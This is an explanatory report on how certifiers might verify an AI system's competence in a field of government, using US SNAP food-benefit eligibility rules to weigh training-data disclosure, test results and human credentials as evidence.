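# Verifying the expertise of AI systems in fields of government: training data, test performance and human credentials as evidence

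## What does it mean for an AI system to be competent in a field of government?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer questions about public rules for officials and for the people those rules affect. A field of government is an area of public rules and decisions with its own body of knowledge, such as food benefits, tax, immigration or privacy regulation. Verifying an AI system's expertise in a field means using evidence an outsider can examine to find out whether it does the field's work well enough for someone to rely on it.

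The most formal result of that inquiry is certification, in which a body other than the developer states that a named system meets a stated standard for a stated use. A certifier could look at the training data, meaning the text and other material from which the AI learned, or at performance on tests and in real use. It could also use the exams and expert judgement through which people earn professional credentials. All three approaches depend on exactly what the certifier is examining and on what "competent" means in the field.

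### Models and systems

Every chatbot contains a model, a large network of numerical values (parameters) that turns input text into output text. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. The model learns grammar and facts this way, including whatever the writing contained about food benefits, along with its errors and repealed rules. Developers then refine the model using examples of good answers, ratings of its outputs and tasks with checkable results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from this "post-training" and from giving models more computing power while they produce an answer. The parameters of each version are fixed when its training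 ends, so they do not reflect later rule changes.

Retrieval partly makes up for this. Software searches a set of documents, or the web, for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input, so the answer can draw on current text. Tools work similarly. The model's output triggers a calculator or a database query, and the result goes back into the input. For example, Code for America (2026), a US nonprofit that works on public services, announced the SNAP Policy Navigator with the AI company Anthropic. It connects Anthropic's general-purpose model to verified federal, state and county policies on food benefits, and is meant for the caseworkers who handle applications.

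An AI system consists of a model together with its instructions, documents, tools and settings. Law and scholarship have been slow to define the boundary between model and system. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", many of them derivative. They propose defining a model as its architecture and trained parameters, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Similarly, under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act (reprinted in the online collection *AI Act Documents*), a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds parts such as a user interface.

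At least one court has already decided a case by distinguishing a model from the components built around it. In a Chinese case that Sun and colleagues describe, the court convicted the developers of a chat application, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. It found them at fault, not the underlying model, because the components they had built around the model had elicited the output.

Expertise, too, depends heavily on what surrounds the model. *Public Benefits Bench*, a test built by the AI evaluation company Vals AI, gave the same models questions about food benefits under different conditions. The average pass rate rose from 28% for the bare models to 58% when they could search the web and ask follow-up questions. Certification should therefore cover the deployed system, since few officials or applicants ever use a bare model. Facts about the model still count as evidence, because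 a flaw from training can survive every repair made around it.

### SNAP and the $10,000 question

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), once called food stamps, helps low-income households in the United States buy food. The Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)*, a primer for Congress updated in November 2026, reports that 42.4 million people in 22.6 million households received benefits in an average month of fiscal year 2025, at about $188 a person. The federal government writes the basic rules and has so far paid for the benefits in full. States decide who is eligible and issue the money, though Vals AI notes that counties run the programme in ten states.

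Federal law also gives states many options. Under the ordinary rules for SNAP, a household must pass tests of income and of assets, such as savings. A state may instead use "broad-based categorical eligibility", which makes households eligible by giving them a minor service, often just a brochure, paid for from a different welfare fund. The state can then raise the income limit and drop the asset test.

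The rules also change, and the dollar limits do so every October. A 2025 federal law extended a strict work requirement to more adults and made fewer immigrants eligible. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, has proposed to restrict broad-based eligibility. According to NPR's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026), public comment closes on December 10, 2026, and the department expects 6.3 million people to lose benefits if the rule takes effect.

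The question of whether someone with $10,000 in the bank can get SNAP illustrates most of this. *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, a series on testing large language models (LLMs) by Propel, a company that builds products for SNAP recipients, uses the question as a quick check on any new model. In December 2026 the answer depends first on the state. The table combines the state list in USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026) with the federal limits that the Congressional Research Service gives for the current fiscal year.

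| Where the household lives | Asset limit | Is $10,000 over it? |
|---|---|---|
| 38 states and the District of Columbia | None for most households | No |
| Nebraska | $25,000 in liquid assets | No |
| Idaho, Indiana | $5,000 | Yes |
| Texas | $5,000, including some vehicle value | Yes |
| Arkansas | $5,500 for 12 months, then the federal limit | Yes |
| Kansas, Mississippi, Missouri, South Dakota, Tennessee, Utah, Wyoming | Federal limit: $3,000, or $4,750 with an elderly or disabled member | Yes |

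The rules also depend on the household. In states with asset limits, a family whose members all receive certain other welfare payments is exempt from the asset test, and money in a pension or education savings plan does not count. In states without limits, the federal rules still apply to some households. The Alaska Division of Public Assistance's *SNAP Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2025) includes in this group any household whose head has not complied with work requirements. In any state, an applicant can still be ineligible because of income.

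Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reproduces several models' answers to a question about SNAP eligibility with $10,000 in savings. The answer from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, was that $10,000 "may make you ineligible for SNAP, as there are asset limits". This is fluent and literally true, but it omits the fact that matters most to the person asking, which is that most states have no such limit for most applicants. A reader would reasonably conclude that applying is a waste of time, which is wrong in most of the country. The answer from the later GPT-5 began "Most states don't care about your savings" and included the explanation that 37 states and the District of Columbia had dropped the limit, so only income would matter there.

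GPT-5's answer is competent in the sense that matters to the user, who learns that the state decides and that an application is probably worthwhile. But its number was out of date. The right number was 38, because Alaska had dropped its limit on July 1, 2025. USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2025) already showed the change in August, and Propel ran its tests in August and September. Propel's own article repeated the old list and credited the best models with getting it right, so the specialist marking the answers was out of date too. A fuller answer would also have asked where the person lives, who is in the household and what it earns.

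### The parts of competence

The example shows why "knows about SNAP" is too coarse a description to certify. A good answer draws on at least five abilities, and a tester can examine each separately.

Knowledge of the rules is the easiest part of competence to test, using short questions with fixed answers. In one of Propel's sample tests, the question is about the maximum monthly benefit for one person, and a program checks the output for "$292". The figure has since risen to $306, so a system that answers correctly today would fail that test as written.

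Applying the rules to a case takes more than recall. The monthly benefit equals the maximum for the household's size minus 30% of its net income, which is income after certain deductions. In the Congressional Research Service's example, a household of three with $400 of net income receives $808 − (0.3 × $400) = $688. A system could state this formula correctly and still get a family's benefit wrong by mishandling the rent or childcare deductions used to calculate net income. To isolate this ability, a tester supplies all the facts and rules and checks the result.

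Real applicants seldom supply all the facts. The $10,000 question omits the state, the income, household members' ages and the kind of account, and a caseworker would ask for them. A test that pairs single questions with single answers cannot show whether a system would also ask, so Vals AI added a condition in which the model converses with a simulated benefits recipient.

Some cases require judgement because the rules leave room for it. Propel describes a scenario in which Maria, a mother of two in North Carolina, applies while still sharing an apartment with her ex, Jordan, because neither can afford to leave the lease. They share a kitchen and a fridge but say they shop and cook separately, and Jordan has covered part of the rent a few times. Under federal rules, people who live together generally form one household if they "customarily" buy food and prepare meals together, but that wording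 doesn't settle how much a shared fridge or an occasional rent payment should count. Propel also points out that a state agency and a legal aid lawyer, who serves only the client, can give different good answers to the same question because their roles differ. A tester has to assess the reasoning in such cases, because an answer key with only one answer would misrepresent the task.

The remaining ability is recognising when to refer a case to someone else. In the Alaska Office of Administrative Hearings' *In the Matter of M. K.*, a mother had put her sons' shares of the state's yearly payment to residents into savings accounts, as court orders required. The state agency counted the accounts, found them over the limit and denied SNAP benefits. On appeal, the hearing office ruled that the money did not count, because she would probably have violated the orders by withdrawing it without the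 court's permission. An AI system that has only the account balances cannot do better than the trained officials who misjudged this case, but it can flag that the court orders raise a legal question and refer the applicant to a person who can read them. Testers also have to penalise needless referrals. A system that sent everyone to the local office would never misstate a rule, but it would be useless to people trying to avoid state phone lines, where Vals AI reports that waits routinely exceed an hour.

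### What each kind of evidence has to assume

None of the three kinds of evidence shows these abilities directly. Each needs an inference, and the inference can fail.

Training on SNAP manuals enables a model to answer SNAP questions only if the model retained the material and can use it, and if better sources outweighed worse ones. Propel observes that websites contradict one another about asset limits, and that a model trained on them may reproduce the wrong version. A system with good retrieval can also answer from a manual that was not in its model's training data, so a manual's absence from that data does not show that the system can't answer questions about it.

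Inferring competence from test performance means generalizing from a sample of tasks to all the tasks of the field. One problem is statistical. Propel imagines a system that gets 99 of 100 policy questions right and suggests that this might justify confidence for most questions. Even if the 100 questions were a random sample of what people really ask, one error would be compatible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, with a true error rate of about 5%. The other problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Propel considers a test that passes any answer to the $10,000 question containing the word "eliminated" or the abbreviation for broad-based eligibility, and warns that it could mislabel answers. An answer could contain either term and still leave the applicant believing that she should not apply, so a high score on such a test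 would measure only the system's vocabulary.

Using human credentials to judge an AI system means applying a standard made for people to a machine. A licensing exam can be short because examiners assume that a candidate who can work out a difficult benefit calculation can also count the people in the household. That assumption does not hold for AI systems. *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of the international report, describes general-purpose models that excel at complex tasks and fail at simple ones such as counting objects. An exam that omits easy tasks because every human candidate can do them therefore omits some tasks that an AI system may fail.

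### Being able to, and doing so reliably

One good answer proves that a system can produce it, but certification for a particular use is a claim about how often the system will give good answers and under what conditions. Propel gave the same wording to 44 models, with the randomness setting at zero. That suits a comparison of models, but applicants phrase the question in their own ways, leave things out or mention their savings in the middle of a longer story about a lost job, and the products they use may run at other settings.

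How reliable a system must be also depends on its use. A caseworker who gets a doubtful answer can check the policy manual, but an applicant who gets the same answer at home may give up. If each of the 22.6 million households on SNAP in 2025 asked one question a year, a system that was right 99% of the time would give about 226,000 wrong answers. A single accuracy figure gives all these errors equal weight, even though some do more harm than others. An ineligible person who is told to apply wastes an afternoon and some of the agency's time, while a family wrongly told not to apply can lose months of food assistance.

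## What does a model's training data show about its expertise?

Idaho's asset limit for SNAP is $5,000. The state chose that figure, and nobody could work it out from general principles. A model that gives it without looking it up either learned it from its training data or guessed correctly. The case for training data as evidence rests on facts like this, which are common in fields of government and include income limits, filing deadlines and lists of exempt payments. If a developer could prove that a model's training data contained no text about Idaho's benefits, a certifier would not need to test the model to rule it out as an authority on those benefits when it can't look anything up.

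Models can infer some facts that no text states. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) gives the example of Mary, whom the training text describes as growing up in France, attending French schools and writing books in French. The text never gives her native language, but a model should assume it is French. This kind of inference is risky with benefit rules, because a model that had learned only that most states have no asset limit would infer that Idaho has none either.

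### How repetition affects recall

A fact's presence in the training data is weak evidence that a model knows it, because models recall a fact much more reliably when many documents repeat it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured this effect in models whose training data anyone can inspect. For each trivia question, they used software to count the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The accuracy of BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25% on questions with about 10 such documents to more than 55% on questions with about 10,000. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers sampled and read contained enough information to answer the question.

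Two checks count against the explanation that rare facts are simply harder. People who could read the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which is the opposite of the models' pattern. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, the second time after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had once had many documents but barely changed on those with few, since the original model had mostly failed those anyway. This is good evidence that relevant documents in the training data cause a model to recall the facts.

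Those models are old, but the pattern has lasted. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites evidence that larger models still show a significant gap between common and rare facts. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. For 16 of the models they fitted this formula:

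quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for the amount of training text about it, and σ converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in scores, and size alone accounts for 42%. Multiplying the model's size by ten adds 1.48 to the sum, while multiplying the number of works by ten adds 0.46. By this estimate, a developer would need well over 1,000 times as much text on a topic to match the effect of making the model ten times larger.

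This result is a correlation, and it concerns bibliographic references, so it may not hold for benefit rules. But scores differ widely between topics even for very large models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Coverage of SNAP probably varies in a similar way. Thousands of web pages explain who can get food benefits in California, and far fewer explain how Nebraska defines liquid assets. A certifier who learned only that "SNAP policy" was in the training data would not know whether many pages or few explained a given rule.

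With full access to the data, someone could make a more detailed forecast. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Large Language Model Capabilities on Closed-Book QA Tasks*, trained three models on 1.5 trillion tokens (fragments of text) and searched all of it for 12,468 simple facts, such as where a company has its headquarters. They began with how often the two halves of a fact appear in the same paragraph, then corrected for how common each half is on its own:

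I(s, o) = P(s, o) × log [P(s, o) / (P(s) × P(o))]

Here P(s, o) is the share of paragraphs that contain both the subject and the answer, P(s) is the share that contain the subject, and P(o) is the share that contain the answer. The measure corrects for words like "Apple", which appear in so many contexts that any single association with them is weak. After the researchers adjusted it for model size, it accounted for at least 84% of the variation in accuracy in models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, compared with 68% to 75% for raw co-occurrence.

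This is the best support for training data as positive evidence, because an auditor could predict which facts a model will probably recall before anyone tests it. But an auditor of a government system would need every document, and most developers do not disclose their data, so checking a claim about the data is a separate problem for outsiders. The facts were also pairs of names, whereas an asset rule links a state, a type of household, a type of account, an amount and a date, and most of these words are as common as "Apple".

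The same data can also produce very different models. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian-language models trained in five sizes on an identical stream of 131 billion tokens. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge rose by about 19.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. A certificate based only on the list of training documents would have been the same for all five.

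### Stored facts that do not come out

A model may have stored a fact and still not give it in its answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the fact and checked whether it could supply what came next. To test whether it could recall the fact, they asked it four questions without the article, two of them in reverse. For example, if the article says that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, a reverse question asks which band played its first gig there. They counted a fact as recalled only if the model usually answered all four questions correctly.

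The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately and 11% to 12% when they could reason first. Recall was worst for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read pages, almost as many as from the most-read pages. Without reasoning, it recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least-read pages, compared with 85% of those from the most-read pages.

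Applicants' questions rarely resemble a manual. The Idaho manual starts from the state and gives its limit, but someone with $10,000 who is deciding where to move might ask which states would count the money. A model that can complete the manual page may still fail to answer this reversed question, and an audit of its training data would not show whether it can.

Refinement after the main training can also weaken what a model learned earlier. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a study which found that models retain facts less well over successive stages of refinement. So even a complete record of the main training data would leave out part of what determines the model's knowledge.

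### Specialised models against general ones

If repetition improves recall, training a model heavily on one field should make it a better specialist, and on one narrow measure it does. In *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*, Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) cut sentences from research papers off just before a technical term and checked how highly a model ranked the missing word. Models with extra training on text close to a field did better on that field's terms. The further training that turns a model into a chatbot generally made them worse again, by amounts that varied between models and fields. However, the test measures only how well a model predicts a field's vocabulary, not whether it can do the field's work.

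Many of the direct comparisons between general and specialised models come from medicine, where the general models usually score higher on benchmarks. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared 38 models on clinical cases and found that general-purpose models consistently outperformed specialised medical ones, although the medical models did well for their size. *CareMedEval dataset* (2025) made a tighter comparison by pairing medical models with the general models they were adapted from. The models appraised biomedical papers with the full text supplied. Several pairs scored about the same, and the general model was sometimes ahead. Only one pair differed by more than chance would explain.

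In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), by contrast, experts judging answers to real questions from clinical practice ranked OpenEvidence, a specialised tool for clinicians, above the other systems. OpenEvidence looks up medical literature before it answers, so its success may be due more to that literature than to its model's training. Whether general models outperform specialised clinical tools is still disputed. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cites one paper whose title contains the claim that they do, and another whose title contains the objection that "limited benchmarks" constrain that conclusion.

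The closest experiment in government seems at first to favour specialisation. In *PolicyLLM*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PolicyBench, a set of about 21,000 questions on US and Chinese public policy at three levels (memorization, understanding and application), and used part of it to train a specialist model, PolicyMoE. PolicyMoE combines a small general model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which was left unchanged, with three trained modules, one for each level, and a router that picks a module for each question. *PolicyLLM* states in its introduction that PolicyMoE "significantly outperforms general-purpose LLMs on policy tasks".

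The paper's own figures do not support that statement. The table compares PolicyMoE's scores with those of its starting model and the range of scores from 11 general models.

| Questions | Starting model | PolicyMoE | Weakest general model | Strongest general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization, US | 23.35% | 35.43% | 46.40% | 59.33% |
| Memorization, China | 36.85% | 41.83% | 41.75% | 62.02% |
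| Understanding, US | 42.31% | 42.78% | 57.71% | 68.95% |
| Understanding, China | 45.68% | 47.02% | 55.51% | 62.92% |
| Application, US | 46.65% | 57.48% | 66.41% | 77.00% |
| Application, China | 64.73% | 69.12% | 68.54% | 80.34% |

PolicyMoE improved on its starting model every time, but it beat a general model in only two of the six rows. Both were on Chinese policy, and in each it beat only the weakest general model, by less than one percentage point. On US policy, it scored below all 11 general models.

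Even the improvement may not reflect better knowledge of policy. The researchers trained PolicyMoE on 80% of PolicyBench and tested it on the rest. They kept all questions about one policy on the same side of the split, so that the training data would not contain answers to the test questions. The model could therefore hardly have learned the dates and provisions of the tested policies from its training questions, yet its largest gain was on US memorization. The starting model scored 23.35% there, slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. A likely explanation is that much of the training taught the model how to answer questions of this type.

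Most of the conflict between these studies comes from which model the specialist is compared with. Comparing a specialist with its own starting model shows whether the extra training helped, as it did for PolicyMoE, but an agency deciding which model to use needs a comparison with the best general model. PolicyMoE has about 7 billion parameters, while the smallest general model it was compared with, among those with a published size, has 27 billion. Because size matters so much to recall, training on text from one field may not be enough for a small specialist to match a much larger general model.

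The type of task matters too. The general models in PolicyBench scored 42% to 62% on memorization and 66% to 80% on application. Bao and colleagues suggest that the application questions depend more on general reasoning, which developers strengthen after the main training, than on mastery of policy. If so, a large general model would have the advantage on benefit calculations that come with all the facts. Specialised text should help most with obscure provisions that the model has to recall unaided. An agency choosing a system for SNAP would need to know which kind of question is most common in its work, and it can't learn that from the label "trained on policy documents".

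### What a model lacks when the data is missing

Missing data supports a firmer conclusion. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. Their stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. The filtered models scored around chance on a test that gave them no list of options to compare, with no apparent loss of general ability. They remained weak in the missing subject through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

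Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, did the same with medicine, which is a better comparison for a professional field. Their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored near chance on questions from US medical licensing exams and Indian medical entrance exams. They did as well as unfiltered models in unrelated subjects and slightly worse in biology. They often answered ordinary health questions with fluent nonsense, such as describing bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Enough further training on medical text brought the models back to the level of an unfiltered one.

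In these experiments, scores fell to about the level of guessing when a subject was absent from the training data. Scores on subjects that were present varied widely. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on one topic and 0.43 on another, though it had presumably seen text on both. A certifier can therefore conclude fairly safely that a model lacks expertise in a subject proven to be missing from its data, but proven coverage is only weak evidence of expertise.

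Proving a gap in a model's knowledge is difficult, however. Rathi and Radford point to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that learned some French from scattered phrases in English web pages. SNAP rules are similarly scattered across news stories, legal aid leaflets and forum posts, so a developer who left out every state manual would still have trained the model on a good deal of SNAP policy, much of it second-hand. To reliably prevent the model from learning SNAP policy, the developer would have to remove the subject wherever it appeared, which nobody building a benefits assistant has a reason to do.

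Even a proven knowledge gap applies only to the model on its own, since retrieval can fill it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data a passage containing the answer, the models answered well.

This evidence is probably most useful for deciding where to test hardest. Kandpal and colleagues compared five large collections of training text and found that questions with many supporting documents in one collection usually had many in the others, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. If the same is true for questions about benefits, a certifier who cannot see a company's private data could still count how often public collections mention each state's rules, then write more test questions for the states mentioned least.

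### When the rule changes

A model's training cutoff is the date after which no new text enters its training data. Coverage before that date is no evidence that the model knows rules adopted after it. Suppose a developer trained a model on every SNAP manual in force in June 2025. Alaska dropped its asset limit for most households on July 1, so the same answer about Alaska would have been right when training ended and wrong a month later. The developer could still truthfully say that it had used the complete official manuals.

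Training a new model on later text solves only part of the problem, because the old rule does not disappear from the data. Archived manuals, news reports and advice pages keep repeating it, often in almost the same words as the new one. Suppose that nine documents in ten give the old Alaska rule and one gives the new, with no date or other clue to separate them. If the model gives probability p to the old version, its average penalty in next-fragment prediction is

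−0.9 log p − 0.1 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.9. The better the model fits this data, the more firmly it favours the repealed rule. Dates in the documents would help, since the model could then learn that the two versions belong to different years. Later training can also teach it to prefer recent rules. But an applicant who asks whether she can get SNAP in Alaska with $10,000 seldom mentions the date, and a bare model has no calendar.

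Research on recall gives some reason to think that real models behave in roughly this way. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites a finding that popular knowledge tends to suppress less popular knowledge on related matters. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists time-dependent facts among those that models have continued to get wrong as they have grown. There is less direct evidence about changing rules. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that do not change, and Bao and colleagues removed superseded policies from PolicyBench. The high storage rates in Calderon's study and the scores on PolicyBench therefore come from easier conditions than SNAP's.

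When a model has learned a fact from many repetitions, the error can be hard to correct once the fact stops being true. Years of articles have explained that most states ignore a SNAP applicant's savings, and models now reproduce this well. If USDA's proposal to restrict broad-based eligibility takes effect, much of that text will immediately become misleading, and only a few documents will describe the new rule at first.

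A developer could delete superseded manuals before training, but officials sometimes need them. A caseworker reviewing a denial from May 2025 has to apply the Alaska rule that was in force then. Labelling each document with the dates its rules were in force would keep old rules available and distinguish them from current ones. Retrieval avoids retraining, and Kandpal and colleagues found that adding three retrieved passages to the question improved accuracy most on rare facts. But someone still has to notice that Alaska has changed its rule and replace the page in the document collection.

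## Can a claim about training data be checked?

Suppose a developer tells a state agency that it trained its model on the full official record of SNAP, including every federal regulation and every state manual. A certifier would want to know whether the developer used those documents and what else it used, since old manuals and mistaken advice pages can conflict with the official text. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, explain that undisclosed data is especially hard to find because an auditor does not know which documents to look for. Stronger checks generally need more access than most developers allow.

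### What developers disclose

The weakest evidence is the developer's own description. Developers often publish a model card, a document that outlines how they built a model and what it is for. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in which only 44.2% of models had a card. Even an accurate card can be too vague to help a certifier. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the card for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which lists among the training data what the company "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations". That description would be accurate whether or not the data included any SNAP manuals.

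The EU's AI Act requires more. Since August 2, 2025, any company that puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, using an official template. The table lists the main requirements in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) and what a certifier of SNAP guidance would still not know.

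| Subject | What the developer must disclose | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Name and link, and the general approach to selecting parts of them | Whether the selection left out particular SNAP pages |
| Websites the developer copied | The top 10% of domain names by amount of content (less for small companies) | Which pages of a state's website it copied |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else | Who supplied it and what it covers |
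| Amount of text | One of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | How much of it concerns benefits |
| Date | Month and year of the latest data collection | Which edition of each manual the developer used |
| Documents retrieved while answering | Nothing | Whether the system has the current manual |

The date is probably the most useful entry, because it rules out training on any manual issued later. But the summary is the developer's own account. The Commission's AI Office can check whether a company has filled in the template correctly and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the notice, the office does not check whether a company used specific content.

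Early compliance was poor. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller organisations, plus a similar document from Microsoft that omitted whole sections. The summary for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models, scored above 90% for both transparency and usefulness, so the template can be completed.

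The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. Five days later, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most of the large US companies had published summaries, most of which received a C for transparency. No company had named the websites it crawled. Most companies mentioned Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version. A certifier therefore could not tell whether a model's copy of the archive came from before or after Alaska dropped its asset limit in July 2025.

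The AI Office can investigate further than the public can. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists its powers to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Such requests could in principle obtain records that the summaries leave out, but a US state agency would have no right to see the replies.

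California's disclosure law, AB 2013, is weaker. Shen and colleagues point out that it assigns enforcement to no particular agency, and that penalties under the state law most likely to apply are capped at $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted text may also face a lawsuit that costs much more. Shen and colleagues compare these disclosures with US food labels, which companies also write themselves. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content, and the agency later stopped random sampling.

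Confidential filing would reduce the risk of exposure. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, many of which run on another company's general-purpose model, or foundation model. The paper suggests a Foundation Model Device Master File, which the model's developer could submit voluntarily. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists possible contents, including the model's architecture, the provenance of its training data, known failures, and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file without reading it. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA's approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a maker of drug capsules that discloses its ingredients to the FDA but not to its customers.

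The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and it would give the FDA a private description of the training data without verifying it. Developers may also choose not to file. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The developer would do the work and answer the regulator's questions, while the device maker would get the approval. Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, thinks openness could become a selling point. A certifier of benefits systems could create a stronger incentive by refusing to certify any system whose model had no file.

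The comment period for the FDA's paper closed on October 19, 2026. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away.

### Tracing datasets to their origins

Even an honest developer may not know exactly what data its model was trained on, because datasets pass through many hands. In a 2023 audit, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of AI researchers and legal experts, traced more than 1,800 text datasets back to their creators and original licences. It reported that popular dataset-sharing sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50% in their licence information.

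People who lose track of a dataset's licence may well lose track of its source and date too, though a wrong licence does not make a SNAP manual inaccurate. A file labelled "state SNAP manuals" could come from the agencies or from an advice site's copies of 2019 editions, and only someone who traced it back would know. Tracing requires the names of the datasets and usually the files. It can show that a dataset's label is accurate, but not that the developer trained the model on that dataset.

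### Testing the model from outside

Membership inference is an attempt to establish from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. It does not require the developer's files, though most versions need the probabilities that the model assigns to each fragment of text, which commercial services often withhold. The simplest version calculates the model's average surprise at a text of n fragments:

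surprise = −(1/n) × Σ log p(fragment | preceding fragments)

Training lowers a model's prediction error on the texts in its training data. If the error is much lower for the Idaho manual than for comparable documents from outside the data, the tester concludes that the model probably trained on the manual. A more refined method, Min-K% Prob, scores only the least predictable fragments of a text, on the theory that unfamiliar text contains a few that are very hard to predict.

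The effect is usually faint, and *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests two reasons. Developers train on enormous datasets and often use each document only once, so a single document may leave little trace. Documents in the training data also share many phrases with documents outside it. SNAP manuals are an extreme case, because consecutive editions can be nearly identical apart from the dollar limits. A test that seemed to detect the Idaho manual might be detecting last year's edition or a legal aid page that quotes the manual.

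Early successes in detecting whether a model had trained on a document were largely a result of poor comparisons. Researchers often took documents from before a model's training cutoff as the "inside" group and later documents as the "outside" group, so the groups also differed in subject and vocabulary. *SoK* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) examined six datasets built this way. A simple classifier found strong differences between the groups in all six from the words in each document alone, without using the model. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a more direct check, which compared older Wikipedia text held out from training with Wikipedia text from after 2023. The detection method Min-K% Prob separated the two although the model had trained on neither, so it was detecting when the text was written rather than whether the model had trained on it.

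Newer methods have the same problem. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares methods on matched and mismatched groups of documents, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores of every method that worked without labelled examples changed significantly on at least three of the seven kinds of text. Each method's largest change was between 0.09 and 0.42. The direction of the change was also unpredictable. On one collection of mathematical web pages, the mismatch raised one method's score by 0.29 and lowered another's by 0.31. A certifier therefore could not correct for the mismatch by subtracting a standard amount.

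*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) raises a more basic objection. A certifier cannot treat a low surprise score for the Idaho manual as proof without knowing how often a model that had never trained on the manual would score equally low. Measuring that rate requires documents that were as likely as the manual to be in the training data but were not included. Nobody has such documents, and using a later edition of the manual brings back the problem of dates.

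A state could prepare for the test by generating 1,000 random strings, publishing one in its manual and keeping the other 999 secret. A model that had not trained on the published string would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of rating it the most probable. If a model did rate it the most probable, that would be good evidence that the model had trained on a copy of that page, but no evidence about the other pages. A failed test would prove little, since the developer's software might have deleted the string as gibberish.

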